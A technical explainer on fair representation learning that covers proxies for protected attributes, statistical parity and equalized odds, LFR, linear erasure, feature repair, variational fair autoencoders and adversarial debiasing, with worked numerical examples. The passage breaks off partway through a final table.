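# Fair Representation Learning by Adversarial Training and Masking, from Classification to Outlier Detection

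## What are fair representations and outlier detectors?

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that re-encodes data about people so that later models can use the data without inferring a trait such as sex or race. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe the result as a transformed dataset that keeps as much task-relevant information as possible and drops information about the protected trait. Outlier detection is the search for records that fit badly with the rest of a dataset, such as one fraudulent insurance claim among thousands of ordinary ones. Detectors can be unfair because they flag what is rare, and, as Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) note in *FAIROD*, members of a small ethnic or age group can be rare in the data without having done anything wrong.

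### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute, written S, is a trait such as sex, race or age on which decisions should not depend. Its values divide people into groups. The obvious way to keep a model from using S is to delete that column from the data, a policy that researchers call fairness through unawareness. It usually fails, because other columns carry the same information. Gonçalves, Gouveia and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of five people, three men and two women, whose marital status divides them as follows:

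| Marital status | Number of men | Number of women |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 2 | 0 |
| Wife | 0 | 1 |
| Single | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a company's past salary decisions favoured men, and the company deletes the Sex column before training a model to imitate those decisions. The data still includes marital status, and a rule that pays husbands more will fit the old decisions fairly well. That rule raises the pay of two of the three men and of neither woman. Marital status is a proxy, which is another feature correlated with the protected attribute, in this case sex.

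It is an uneven proxy, though, because "husband" settles a person's sex while "single" reveals almost nothing about it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) tests features value by value because an average measure such as correlation can miss a revealing value that only a few records have. It counts a feature as a proxy if any one value, or any range of values, shifts the odds of group membership by more than a chosen factor. A fixed probability threshold would treat groups of different sizes unequally. To make someone 95 per cent likely to belong to a group, a value must multiply the odds by 19 if the group is half the population, but by about 614 if it is 3 per cent.

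The best-known real-world proxy is the neighbourhood. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) cites redlining, in which lenders used an applicant's address to discriminate by race or class. A combination of features can also be a proxy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a browsing history, where no single visit reveals much about a person's sex but the whole history may reveal it quite reliably.

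Deleting the proxies too would close the gap, but it would also discard useful information. The length of a person's credit history, one of Sharma's examples, helps predict repayment but also reveals age. A lender that drops the column to hide age also loses the information about repayment. Fair representation learning is an attempt to separate the two.

### Encoders, and who does the encoding

A classifier is a function that takes a person's features, X, and returns a decision or a probability, such as the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. To train one, engineers choose a loss function, which expresses the model's error as a single number, and a computer adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to reduce that number. For yes-or-no questions, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.11 if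 that probability was 0.9 and about 2.30 if it was 0.1. This formula doesn't include S, so training will use a proxy for S if doing so lowers the loss.

As Wan, Zha and colleagues (2021) explain in *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness*, a deep learning model usually has two stages. An encoder turns X into a list of numbers Z, called the representation or embedding, and a second stage turns Z into the prediction. Z is normally used only inside the model, but in fair representation learning it is the output, and whoever makes the predictions receives it in place of X. The encoder's training includes some penalty for information about S in Z.

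A representation altered in this way is called a masked representation, and from here on "masking" always means hiding group membership. In machine learning, the word also commonly refers to blanking out parts of an input and training a model to fill them in, a technique unrelated to fairness.

Handing over Z allows one party to encode the data and another to use it. The idea goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). Its main example was an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, which a credit card company then used to decide which card to offer. The paper treated the network as a trusted data owner and the card company as a vendor that need not be trusted. Its method assumed a measure of how similar any two people are for the task at hand, and such measures are hard to obtain. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel,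 Wu and colleagues, 2013) kept the two parties but had the trusted one learn its encoding from data, using a method known as LFR.

Asking a vendor to be fair may not be enough, because a vendor that profits from selling predictions will seek accuracy and may favour some groups to get it, deliberately or otherwise (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*). McNamara and colleagues add a third party. In their lending example, a credit bureau encodes the data, a bank makes the decisions, and a government authority oversees both. The bureau can encode the data without seeing the bank's records of who repaid.

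Suppose that Z has the same distribution in both groups, so that P(Z = z | S = 0) = P(Z = z | S = 1) for every possible z. A classifier that receives only Z gives a positive decision for some set of values z. The share of a group that receives a positive decision is the sum of P(Z = z | S) over that set, and this sum is the same for both groups whatever the set is. The guarantee therefore does not depend on the vendor's skill or motives. *FARE* (2022) describes this as a separation of responsibility, in which even users who want to discriminate are unable to. In practice, encoders only bring the two distributions close together, and how close has to be measured.

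### Three fairness criteria

Equal shares of yes decisions are one standard of fairness among several. The three that matter most here differ in whether they take account of the true answer, written Y. Take a lender with 100 applicants from each of two groups, and suppose that it is possible to find out afterwards who would have repaid (the figures are invented):

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
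| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay, and approved | 40 | 16 |
| Would default | 50 | 80 |
| Would default, but approved | 5 | 16 |
| All approved | 45 | 32 |

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires that every group receive the positive decision at the same rate. The lender approves 45 per cent of group A and 32 per cent of group B, so it misses parity by 13 percentage points.

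Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives that take Y into account. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among the actual positives, here the people who would repay. The lender passes because it approves 80 per cent of them in each group, 40 of 50 in group A and 16 of 20 in group B. Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among the actual negatives, here the people who would default. The lender approves 5 of 50 in group A (10 per cent) and 16 of 80 in group B (20 per cent), so it fails equalized odds.

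The criteria conflict because the groups have different base rates. The share that truly belongs to the positive class is 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. If the lender halves its mistaken approvals in group B from 16 to 8, it satisfies equalized odds, but its approval rate there falls to 24 per cent and the parity gap widens from 13 points to 21. If it seeks parity by approving 13 more people in group B, at least nine of the new loans go to people who will default, because only four people who would repay remain unapproved. A perfect classifier, one that approves exactly those who would repay, meets both of the criteria that use Y but misses parity by 30 points. Hardt and colleagues raise this as one of two objections to statistical parity.

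They also object that careless decisions can satisfy parity. The lender could approve 45 people from group B by drawing lots. Parity would hold exactly, but on average only 9 of the 20 good risks in that group would get a loan, compared with 40 of 50 in group A. Shekhar and colleagues call this kind of outcome "laziness".

Both objections also apply to masked representations. If an encoder hides S completely, every classifier built on its output satisfies statistical parity, so none can be perfect when the base rates differ between groups. These classifiers may still violate equal opportunity, because Z can have the same overall distribution in both groups but separate good risks from bad ones much better in one group than in the other.

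### Autoencoders and outlier scores

So far the training data have included the right answers, but an outlier detector usually has to learn without them. For example, it may have to find fraudulent insurance claims when nobody has marked which ones are fraudulent. A common substitute is to measure how well each record fits the patterns in the rest, and a standard tool for this is the autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a record X into a shorter code Z, and its decoder tries to rebuild X from Z. The squared distance between the record and its copy is called the reconstruction error. The training loss is the average of this error over all records, so no labels are needed. After training, each record's own error is its outlier score. The reasoning is that the short code has room only for the patterns most records share, so an unusual record will be rebuilt less accurately.

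A small example adapted from *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows the mechanism. Suppose every normal record is a pair of equal numbers, such as (3, 3). One number is then enough for the code. The encoder averages the pair, and the decoder outputs that average twice. The record (3, 3) is reconstructed exactly, with an error of 0. The record (5, 1) has the same average, so it is also reconstructed as (3, 3). Its error is 2² + 2² = 8, and the detector flags it as an outlier.

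Reconstruction error is sometimes a poor measure of whether a record is an outlier. The point (100, 100) may lie far from anything in the training data, yet the autoencoder copies it perfectly and gives it a score of 0. Bouman and Heskes prove that linear autoencoders always make such errors and find similar ones experimentally in non-linear networks. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, describe the same fault in images, where an autoencoder trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s may also reproduce a 1 with little error. They also describe the opposite fault, in which an autoencoder with too little capacity keeps what all normal records have in common but discards details specific to one kind, so normal records of that kind get high scores.

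To turn scores into decisions, the user sets a threshold and flags every record above it. Often a quota determines the threshold. *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* (2025), for example, counts the 5 per cent of records with the highest errors as anomalies. A quota produces flags even if the data contain no real outliers. It also fixes the total number of flags, so fewer flags for one group mean more for another. With 1,000 claims, 900 from a majority and 100 from a minority, a 5 per cent quota yields 50 flags. A group's flag rate is the share of its records that the detector flags. Statistical parity requires equal flag rates, which here would mean 45 flags for the majority and 5 for the minority. If the majority received 30 flags and the minority 20, their flag rates would be 3.3 and 20 per cent.

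The other two criteria also apply to detectors, but their moral importance changes because an approved loan is a benefit, whereas a flag leads to an investigation. If "would repay" in the lending table is replaced with "fraudulent" and "approved" with "flagged", equal opportunity still holds, since the detector catches 80 per cent of the fraud in each group. Yet an honest member of group B is twice as likely to be investigated as an honest member of group A, which violates equalized odds but not equal opportunity. Neither criterion can be used during training, because both depend on Y.

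Researchers test a detector on labelled data, withholding the labels from the detector. Their usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true outlier scores above a randomly chosen normal record. If two outliers score 8 and 3, and three normal records score 5, 2 and 1, the outlier scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold or on S. A detector can rank the population well overall and still do badly within a small group, so Shekhar and colleagues also calculate the AUC for each group separately and compare the two.

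## How can a representation hide group membership without an adversary?

Many fair encoders train against an adversary, a second model that learns to predict group membership S from the representation while the encoder learns to make it fail. Other encoders train without a second model by keeping small the value of a chosen formula that measures how much the representations of two groups differ. Any such formula captures only some kinds of difference. One that compares only averages, for example, misses a difference in spread, which a predictor can use to tell the groups apart. The choice of formula therefore determines which predictors the encoder can defeat.

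### How LFR encodes a person

LFR, the 2013 method of Zemel and colleagues, describes people by how closely they resemble a small set of prototypes. A prototype is an imaginary person with a value for every feature, and training adjusts those values. If vₖ is the k-th prototype and d is the squared distance, a person with features xₙ has the following membership in it:

Mₙₖ = exp(−d(xₙ, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(xₙ, vⱼ))

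A softmax turns the distances into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the nearest prototype gets the largest number. The list of these numbers, called memberships, is the person's representation.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms, L = Az·Lz + Ax·Lx + Ay·Ly. The first, Lz, measures parity. It is the sum, over all prototypes, of the absolute difference between the two groups' average memberships. It is 0 if the averages match for every prototype and 2 if the groups have no prototypes in common.

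Lx is a reconstruction error, as in an autoencoder. LFR reconstructs each person as a mixture of prototypes, x̂ₙ = Σₖ Mₙₖvₖ, and Lx is the sum of the squared distances between people and their reconstructions. Each prototype also has a learned number wₖ between 0 and 1, the probability of a positive label for someone who belongs to it entirely. LFR predicts each person's label using the same mixture weights, ŷₙ = Σₖ Mₙₖwₖ, and Ly is the total log loss of these predictions.

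LFR also learns a weight for each feature in the distance d, so it does not need a ready-made measure of similarity, unlike the method of Dwork and colleagues. It learns separate weights for each group because a feature can mean different things in different communities. Zemel and colleagues give the example of university admissions, where economics grades may predict success in one community, while sporting excellence may predict it in another. The drawback is that the encoder needs the value of S for every new person.

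A small Lz keeps predictions close to parity, although Lz is not computed from them. Since ŷₙ is linear in the memberships, a group's average prediction is Σₖ wₖ times the group's average membership in prototype k. If the groups have equal average memberships, their average predictions are equal whatever the values of wₖ. More generally, the gap between their average predictions is at most Lz/2, because each wₖ lies between 0 and 1.

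### A worked example

Take four people with a single feature. The two majority members have the values 0 and 1, and the two minority members have the values 1 and 2. With two prototypes and no feature weights, three possible placements give these results:

| | Prototypes at 0 and 2 | Prototypes at 0.5 and 1.5 | Both prototypes at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership in the first prototype, person at 0 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.5 |
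| Same, people at 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Same, person at 2 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.5 |
| Majority average | 0.741 | 0.690 | 0.5 |
| Minority average | 0.259 | 0.310 | 0.5 |
| Lz | 0.964 | 0.762 | 0 |
| Lx | 0.003 | 0.767 | 2 |

With prototypes at 0 and 2, the copies are almost perfect. The person at 0 is copied as 0.036. But the groups' average memberships differ by 0.482 for each prototype, so Lz is 0.964. If the second prototype has a prediction of 1 (yes) and the first has a prediction of 0 (no), the average prediction is 0.259 for the majority and 0.741 for the minority. The gap between these averages is 0.482, which equals Lz/2.

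With both prototypes at 1, all four people have the same memberships and the same copy, so nobody can infer their group or anything else about them, and every prediction is the same. The copies of the people at 0 and 2 are each off by 1, which gives Lx = 2.

The weights determine which of these outcomes occurs. Ignoring Ly, the collapsed solution has a lower loss than the prototypes at 0 and 2 once Az is more than about twice Ax. This threshold also depends on the size of the dataset, because Lx and Ly are sums over people and Lz is not. With 4,000 people in the same proportions, Az would have to be about 2,000 times Ax, so weights that work on one dataset may fail on another.

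### Which predictors LFR defeats

The argument for parity covers only average predictions that are linear in the memberships. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* that other predictors can still violate parity. Suppose half of group A has memberships (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), while everyone in group B has (0.5, 0.5). Both groups average 0.5 for each prototype, so Lz is 0, but anyone can tell a person's group with certainty from that person's memberships.

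Parity can also fail for yes-or-no decisions. If w is 0.9 for the first prototype and 0.1 for the second, the predictions are 0.9 or 0.1 in group A and 0.5 throughout group B. Both groups average 0.5, but a lender that approves everyone above 0.6 accepts half of group A and nobody from group B.

The data owner could avoid this by drawing one prototype at random for each person, using the memberships as probabilities, and releasing only its number. If Lz were 0, that number would have the same distribution in both groups, and every classifier built on it would satisfy parity. The theory in the 2013 paper treats Z as such a draw. Users usually work with the full list of memberships, which carries more information about the person and potentially about S.

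### LFR in experiments

Zemel and colleagues tested LFR on three datasets that many later papers also use. German contains 1,000 bank customers with good or bad credit, Adult contains 45,222 people with incomes above or below $50,000, and Health contains 147,473 patients labelled by whether they spent any days in hospital in a given year. The protected attribute was sex in Adult and age in the other two. They measured discrimination as the gap between the groups' average predictions. LFR reduced this gap to very low values on all three datasets and kept accuracy fairly high. A competing method, which relabelled the training data and then used a naive Bayes classifier, did well on Adult but much worse on Health.

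On Adult, the largest gap in average membership for any prototype was 0.0027. With ten prototypes, for example, a gap of that size would limit the difference in average predictions to about 1.4 percentage points. The researchers also trained a model to predict S from the memberships, and its accuracy fell much of the way to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. But that model was also linear in the memberships, so a small Lz guaranteed that it would predict S poorly.

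Another experiment tested whether a masked representation can serve a task it was not trained for. The researchers removed age from the Adult features, trained LFR with income as the label and sex as S, and then used the memberships to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7 per cent lower than that of a linear model trained on the original features, while discrimination was more than 97 per cent lower.

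Later tests are less flattering. Louizos and colleagues confirmed that LFR combined high accuracy with low discrimination on Adult, but a random forest, a non-linear method that pools many decision trees, could still predict S from its representation. *Learning Representational Disparities* (2025) reimplemented LFR and matched the original accuracy and discrimination figures on Adult and German. By contrast, *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) obtained labels that were close to useless. Its third dataset, COMPAS, contains records of criminal defendants. The ratio in the table compares the two groups' rates of positive labels, so 1 means parity:

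| Dataset | Positive labels, original | Positive labels, after LFR | Ratio, original | Ratio, after LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 23.9% | 9.5% | 0.360 | 0.601 |
| COMPAS | 53.0% | 3.1% | 0.788 | 0.786 |
| German | 70.0% | 100% | 0.897 | 1 |

On German, LFR gave everyone the same label, so the ratio is perfect. This is the collapse from the worked example. On COMPAS, nearly all the positive labels disappeared and the ratio did not improve. LFR also scored a perfect 1 for consistency on all three datasets, but consistency measures whether similar people receive the same label, so a nearly constant label always scores well.

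Two benchmarks from 2026 also found drawbacks to LFR. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) studied synthetic data made with privacy protection and found that LFR altered the data more aggressively than the other pre-processing methods it compared. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) trained XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, on several fair representations with gender as S. A newer pretrained encoder gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than LFR. LFR can still work as its inventors reported, but users have to check that its output has not collapsed, and a fairness score alone is not enough to tell.

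LFR is still easy to obtain. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) documents the implementation in the AIF360 toolkit, and the open-source Python library Fairlearn added one in version 0.13.0. By default, the Fairlearn version gives all three terms a weight of 1 and uses only two prototypes. Each person's memberships in the two prototypes add up to 1, so this setting reduces each person to a single number. The labels and the protected attribute are optional. Without labels, the software drops Ly, which makes LFR usable for outlier detection. Without the protected attribute, it drops the parity term, so the output has no protection.

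### Linear erasure: equal averages

Linear erasure edits a representation that another model has already produced, whereas LFR builds a new one. *LEACE* (2023) proves that if every group has the same average vector, no linear model can predict S better than a constant guess under any convex loss (a class that includes the usual log loss). The converse also holds, so if the averages differ, some linear model can do better than a constant guess.

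One half of the proof assumes that the groups have equal average vectors. A linear model's average prediction for a group is its prediction for the group's average vector, so the groups' average predictions are equal too. With a convex loss, replacing each group's predictions by their average can't increase the expected loss. This replacement makes every prediction the same, so the linear model was no better than a constant guess.

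The method subtracts from each vector the part that varies with S:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

W rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P picks out the directions that covary with S, which for two groups is a single direction, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Among all linear edits that equalise the group averages, the resulting edit changes the vectors least. Calculating it requires only means and covariances, with no training loop.

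*LEACE* tested the formula by predicting people's professions from short biographies encoded by BERT, a language model, with gender as S. Erasure lowered accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, while the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent but widened the gap to 0.158. Equal averages therefore do not guarantee equal opportunity, and a vendor who retrains for accuracy can undo part of the reduction in the gap.

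LEACE's guarantee does not cover non-linear predictors. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to photographs of faces encoded by four image models and tried to recover attributes such as high cheekbones. On new images, linear attackers reached an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, but neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

Erasure reduces task performance more when S is associated with the task. He and colleagues also studied chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the label and the presence of a chest tube as the attribute to hide. Most patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, so hiding the tube also hid much of the diagnosis. LEACE lowered the AUC of a linear diagnosis model from 0.907 to 0.731, but lowered the AUC of a neural network only from 0.918 to 0.897. Most of the information about the diagnosis was still there, but in a form that linear models could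 not use.

To fix this, they equalised averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, which brought the linear model back up to 0.865 but gave up parity over the whole population. They prove that when the label and S are associated, a representation can have equal averages both overall and within each label only if linear models cannot use it to predict the label at all. This is a linear counterpart of the conflict between statistical parity and equalized odds.

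A simpler related method, the correlation remover, works directly on tables. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as predicting each feature from S by least squares and subtracting the prediction. This removes only the linear correlation with S. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, XGBoost, a nonlinear model, was much less fair with the transformed features than with the raw data.

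### Feature repair and feature masks

Feature repair equalises a feature's whole distribution across groups, not just its average. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with invented exam scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A correlation remover would align the averages but leave the women's scores twice as spread out as the men's, so extreme scores would still come disproportionately from women.

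Repair finds each person's rank within their own group, then replaces their score with the median of the scores at that rank in every group. With two groups, the median is halfway between the two scores. For example, a man with 500 and a woman with 750 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. After repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. Everyone keeps their rank within their group, so a lender can still prefer the stronger applicants.

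A partial repair moves each score part of the way. At half strength, the man would receive 562.5 and the woman 687.5. The repair needs features with a natural order, and Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered categories before running their experiments. They measured usefulness by averaging the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Full repair lowered this average from about 74 to 72 per cent on Adult, but from about 72 to 50 per cent on German.

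The method repairs each feature separately. After a full repair, even a non-linear predictor can learn nothing about S from any single feature. Linear models that use all the features can't predict S either, because the group averages are equal. But a non-linear model can still predict S from combinations of features. Suppose two yes-or-no features are each "yes" for half of each group, but always agree in group A and always disagree in group B. Repair leaves them unchanged, so comparing the two features still identifies every person's group.

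A feature mask is a cruder tool, a list of multipliers that keeps some features and shrinks or deletes others. *Fairness-Aware Node Representation Learning* (2021) trains on networks of connected people and deletes features at random, with a higher probability for features that correlate more strongly with S. Later methods learn the mask. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025) trains a mask to shrink the gap between the groups' average embeddings, which guards mainly against linear predictors. *FairSplit* (2026) learns a yes-or-no mask that divides the coordinates of an embedding into a fair part and a sensitive part. It penalises dependence between the fair part and S using HSIC, a measure that also captures non-linear relationships. A yes-or-no mask must assign each coordinate entirely to one part, so it cannot separate useful and sensitive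 information mixed in the same coordinate.

The name can also refer to a different technique, used in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018), which trains a classifier with S among its inputs and then sets S to the same value for everyone when making predictions. Because S is available during training, the classifier relies less on proxies for it. For a support vector machine on Adult, this cut the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions from 16.3 to 9.2 percentage points compared with training without S, while accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. However, the proxies stay in the data, so the technique offers no protection if someone else trains a new model on that data.

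### The variational fair autoencoder: matching whole distributions

To keep any predictor from inferring group membership, an encoder must give the full representation the same distribution in both groups, including the relationships between its coordinates. Louizos and colleagues designed the variational fair autoencoder to do this in two ways.

The first is its architecture. For each person, the encoder produces the mean and variance of a normal distribution and draws Z from it at random. The decoder then reconstructs the person's data from Z and S. Since the decoder receives S separately, Z doesn't need to carry it. The training loss also penalizes the encoder's distribution for departing from a standard normal, which is the same for both groups. Any information in Z that doesn't improve the reconstruction therefore adds to the loss, and information about S is largely redundant.

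Labels complicate matters. A model trained without them may discard what is needed to predict Y, so the researchers added a part that keeps Z informative about Y. But if Y is correlated with S, information about Y brings some information about S with it. Their second device is a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = ‖average of ψ(z) in group 0 − average of ψ(z) in group 1‖²

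Here ψ is a long list of non-linear functions, and their experiments use 500 randomly chosen cosines. The list matters because groups with equal averages can differ in other ways. In the earlier case with memberships of 0 or 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B, both groups average 0.5, but the squares average 0.5 in group A and 0.25 in group B. With a suitable infinite list of functions and unlimited data, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A real encoder uses a finite list and small batches, so it only approaches that ideal.

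On Adult, the method removed S more thoroughly than LFR while keeping most of the information about income, and the MMD penalty reduced discrimination considerably. On Health, a random forest could still predict S better than chance. Only 15 per cent of the patients in Health went to hospital, and every classifier predicted "no" for almost everybody, so it is hard to tell from that dataset how much removing S lowers accuracy.

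Hiding S can even improve accuracy if S has nothing to do with the task. Louizos and colleagues tried to identify 38 people in photographs taken under five lighting directions. When they hid the lighting direction, accuracy rose from 78 to about 85 per cent. A linear model's accuracy at predicting the lighting direction fell from 96 to 56.5 per cent, still far above the 20 per cent expected from a uniform guess. The tradeoff between hiding an attribute and keeping accuracy is usually worse for protected attributes, because sex or age often correlates with the outcome.

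### Mutual information: a limit for every classifier

Matching distributions exactly may discard too much useful information, so a data owner may prefer to allow a small, known amount of leakage. Mutual information, I(Z; S), can measure this leakage as the average reduction in uncertainty about S from learning Z. It is zero only if Z and S are independent. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* proves that a cap on I(Z; S) also caps the parity gap of every classifier that uses only Z.

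The cap on information about group membership, S, has to be tight. If two groups are equal in size, it takes one bit to state a person's group. A classifier with a parity gap of 10 percentage points needs at least 0.0072 bits of information about S. To rule out such a gap for every classifier, the cap must therefore be less than 1 per cent of that one bit.

Nobody can compute I(Z; S) exactly from a finite sample of complicated data, and a training method needs an upper bound on it, since pushing down a lower bound could leave the true value high. The paper splits the quantity into two parts that are easier to bound:

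I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S)

The first part is everything Z reveals about a person's features. The method bounds it from above with a penalty for departing from a fixed distribution, as in the variational autoencoder. The second part is what Z reveals about a person's features when their group is already known. To bound it from below, the method trains a scoring function to identify which of several people in the same group a given Z came from. If the function succeeds, Z contains information about individuals beyond their group.

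The method also maximises the information that Z adds about Y once S is known. Maximising all information about Y would conflict with hiding S whenever the two are correlated. In tests on Adult and a version of the Health data, the researchers trained several encoders at many settings and plotted the accuracy and parity gap that each one allowed. They summarised each plot by an area between 0 and 1, where a larger area means better combinations of accuracy and parity. Their method scored 0.307 on Adult and 0.319 on Health, against 0.251 and 0.202 for the best alternative. The theorem holds for any classifier, but applying it to a real dataset depends on how well the bounds estimated from the training sample hold for new people.

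## How does an adversary remove group membership from a representation?

An adversary, the second model that tries to predict S from the representation, replaces the fixed formulas in the previous section. Unlike the MMD, which compares the same list of functions throughout training, an adversary changes along with the representation. If the encoder removes one difference between the groups, the adversary can learn to detect another in its next updates. The drawback is that the encoder's objective keeps changing as the adversary does, so training may never settle.

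### The minimax game

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, brought this idea to fair representation learning. Their model has four neural networks: an encoder, a decoder, a predictor that estimates the label Y from Z, and the adversary. A single loss connects them:

L = αC + βD + γE

C is the reconstruction error and E is the predictor's log loss. D is the negative of the adversary's log loss, so it is high when the adversary predicts S well. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each term. Training is a minimax game in which the encoder, decoder and predictor are adjusted to lower L and the adversary is adjusted to raise it. C and E don't depend on the adversary's parameters, so the adversary can raise L only by raising D. This lowers its own log loss, as in ordinary training.

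An encoder that minimised only D could give everyone the same Z, the collapse already seen in LFR. C and E prevent this by favouring an informative Z, and either is enough on its own. Setting α = 0 gives a model for a single prediction task, while setting γ = 0 removes the need for labels, which later made the design attractive for outlier detection.

In principle the adversary should train to its optimum after every change to the encoder, but that would take far too long. Edwards and Storkey instead update the adversary by a small step on one batch of records and the other three networks on the next, and whichever networks are not being updated stay fixed. A solution of the game is a fixed point of this procedure, so training would stay there once it arrived, but it is not guaranteed to arrive.

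The researchers compared their model with LFR on Adult and on Diabetes, a set of about 100,000 American hospital records with race as S and readmission as the label. They tried 100 random settings of each method's weights and sizes. For each value of t between 0 and 3, they picked the setting with the highest accuracy minus t times the parity gap. The adversarial model scored higher at every t on both datasets, and most of the differences were statistically significant. On Adult, raising β relative to γ lowered the parity gap roughly in proportion until a point where further increases had little effect.

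The same adversarial training also removed printed text from photographs of faces. Some training images had text and others did not, but no face appeared both with and without it. LFR would do poorly on this task because it can only rebuild an image as a blend of template images.

### Gradient reversal

A simpler way to train both sides comes from research on domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on one kind of data, such as book reviews, has to work on another, such as reviews of kitchen appliances. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) developed the theory. These papers train the encoder to hide which domain a record came from, and fairness research uses the same method to hide S.

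Neural networks train by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to compute the gradient, a measure of how much each parameter affects the loss. Training then moves each parameter a small step against the gradient. The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes Z through unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. The adversary therefore learns to predict S, while the reversed gradient trains the encoder to make S harder to predict. One backward pass is enough to update the whole network, so training doesn't need to alternate between the encoder and the adversary.

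Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, used this layer in a classifier. If L_Y is the loss for the label, L_S the adversary's loss and μ the step size, the updates are:

encoder parameters ← encoder parameters − μ(∇L_Y − λ∇L_S)

adversary parameters ← adversary parameters − μ∇L_S

In an invented example, everyone in group 1 has the feature x = 1 and everyone in group 0 has x = −1, with equal numbers in each group. The encoder multiplies x by a number w. The adversary multiplies the result by a number a and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). If w and a both start at 1, the adversary gives each person's true group a probability of σ(1) = 0.731, and its loss is 0.313. The gradient of that loss is −0.269 with respect to both w and a. With a step size of 0.1,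 a rises to 1.027. Ordinary training would also raise w to 1.027, making the groups easier to tell apart, but gradient reversal lowers w to 0.973 with λ = 1 and to 0.946 with λ = 2.

λ sets how strongly the encoder responds to the adversary relative to its main task. At λ = 0 the encoder ignores the adversary, which then only measures how much Z reveals about S. In the version of Beutel and colleagues, λ leaves the adversary's own updates alone, so it learns at full speed even when the pressure on the encoder is light. The layer is still in use. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) applies it to RoBERTa, a language model that encodes text, and varies its strength to trace the tradeoff between fairness and performance.

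### Adversarial debiasing

An adversary can also work on a model's output instead of its representation. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) gave the adversary only the prediction Ŷ, as the output layer's probability rather than the final yes or no. This method, which they called adversarial debiasing, suits an organisation that makes its own decisions and doesn't hand data to a vendor.

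Their predictor, with parameters W, moves against the following direction, where L_P is the prediction loss and L_A is the adversary's loss:

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

The first part improves the predictions. The second subtracts whatever portion of the first lies along the adversary's gradient, since a step could otherwise improve the predictions but also help the adversary. The third raises the adversary's loss.

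An example with invented numbers shows why the projection is needed. A predictor has two parameters. Raising the first by one small unit raises the predictor's loss L_P by 2 and the adversary's loss L_A by 1. Raising the second by the same amount raises L_P by 3 and does not change L_A. The gradients are therefore (2, 3) and (1, 0). With α = 1 and no projection, the direction is (2, 3) − (1, 0) = (1, 3). The predictor moves against this direction, so it lowers the first parameter, which lowers the adversary's loss when the aim is to raise it. The projection of (2, 3) onto (1, 0) is (2, 0), and subtracting that too gives (−1, 3). The first parameter now rises, which raises the adversary's loss, and the second falls, which still improves the predictions.

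The projection alone would stop the predictor from helping the adversary, but it would not remove information about S that the output already contains. Random noise in small batches would probably let some more in.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the effect on artificial data. Each person has a group r, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a hidden quality v, drawn from a normal distribution with mean r and variance 1. The model sees r and u, a noisy measurement of v. The label is positive if a second noisy measurement of v is above zero. An ordinary logistic regression learns the score 0.7u + 0.7r, and after adversarial training for parity the score becomes 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. If the model says yes whenever its score is above zero, the two rules compare as follows:

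| | 0.7u + 0.7r | 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, r = 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
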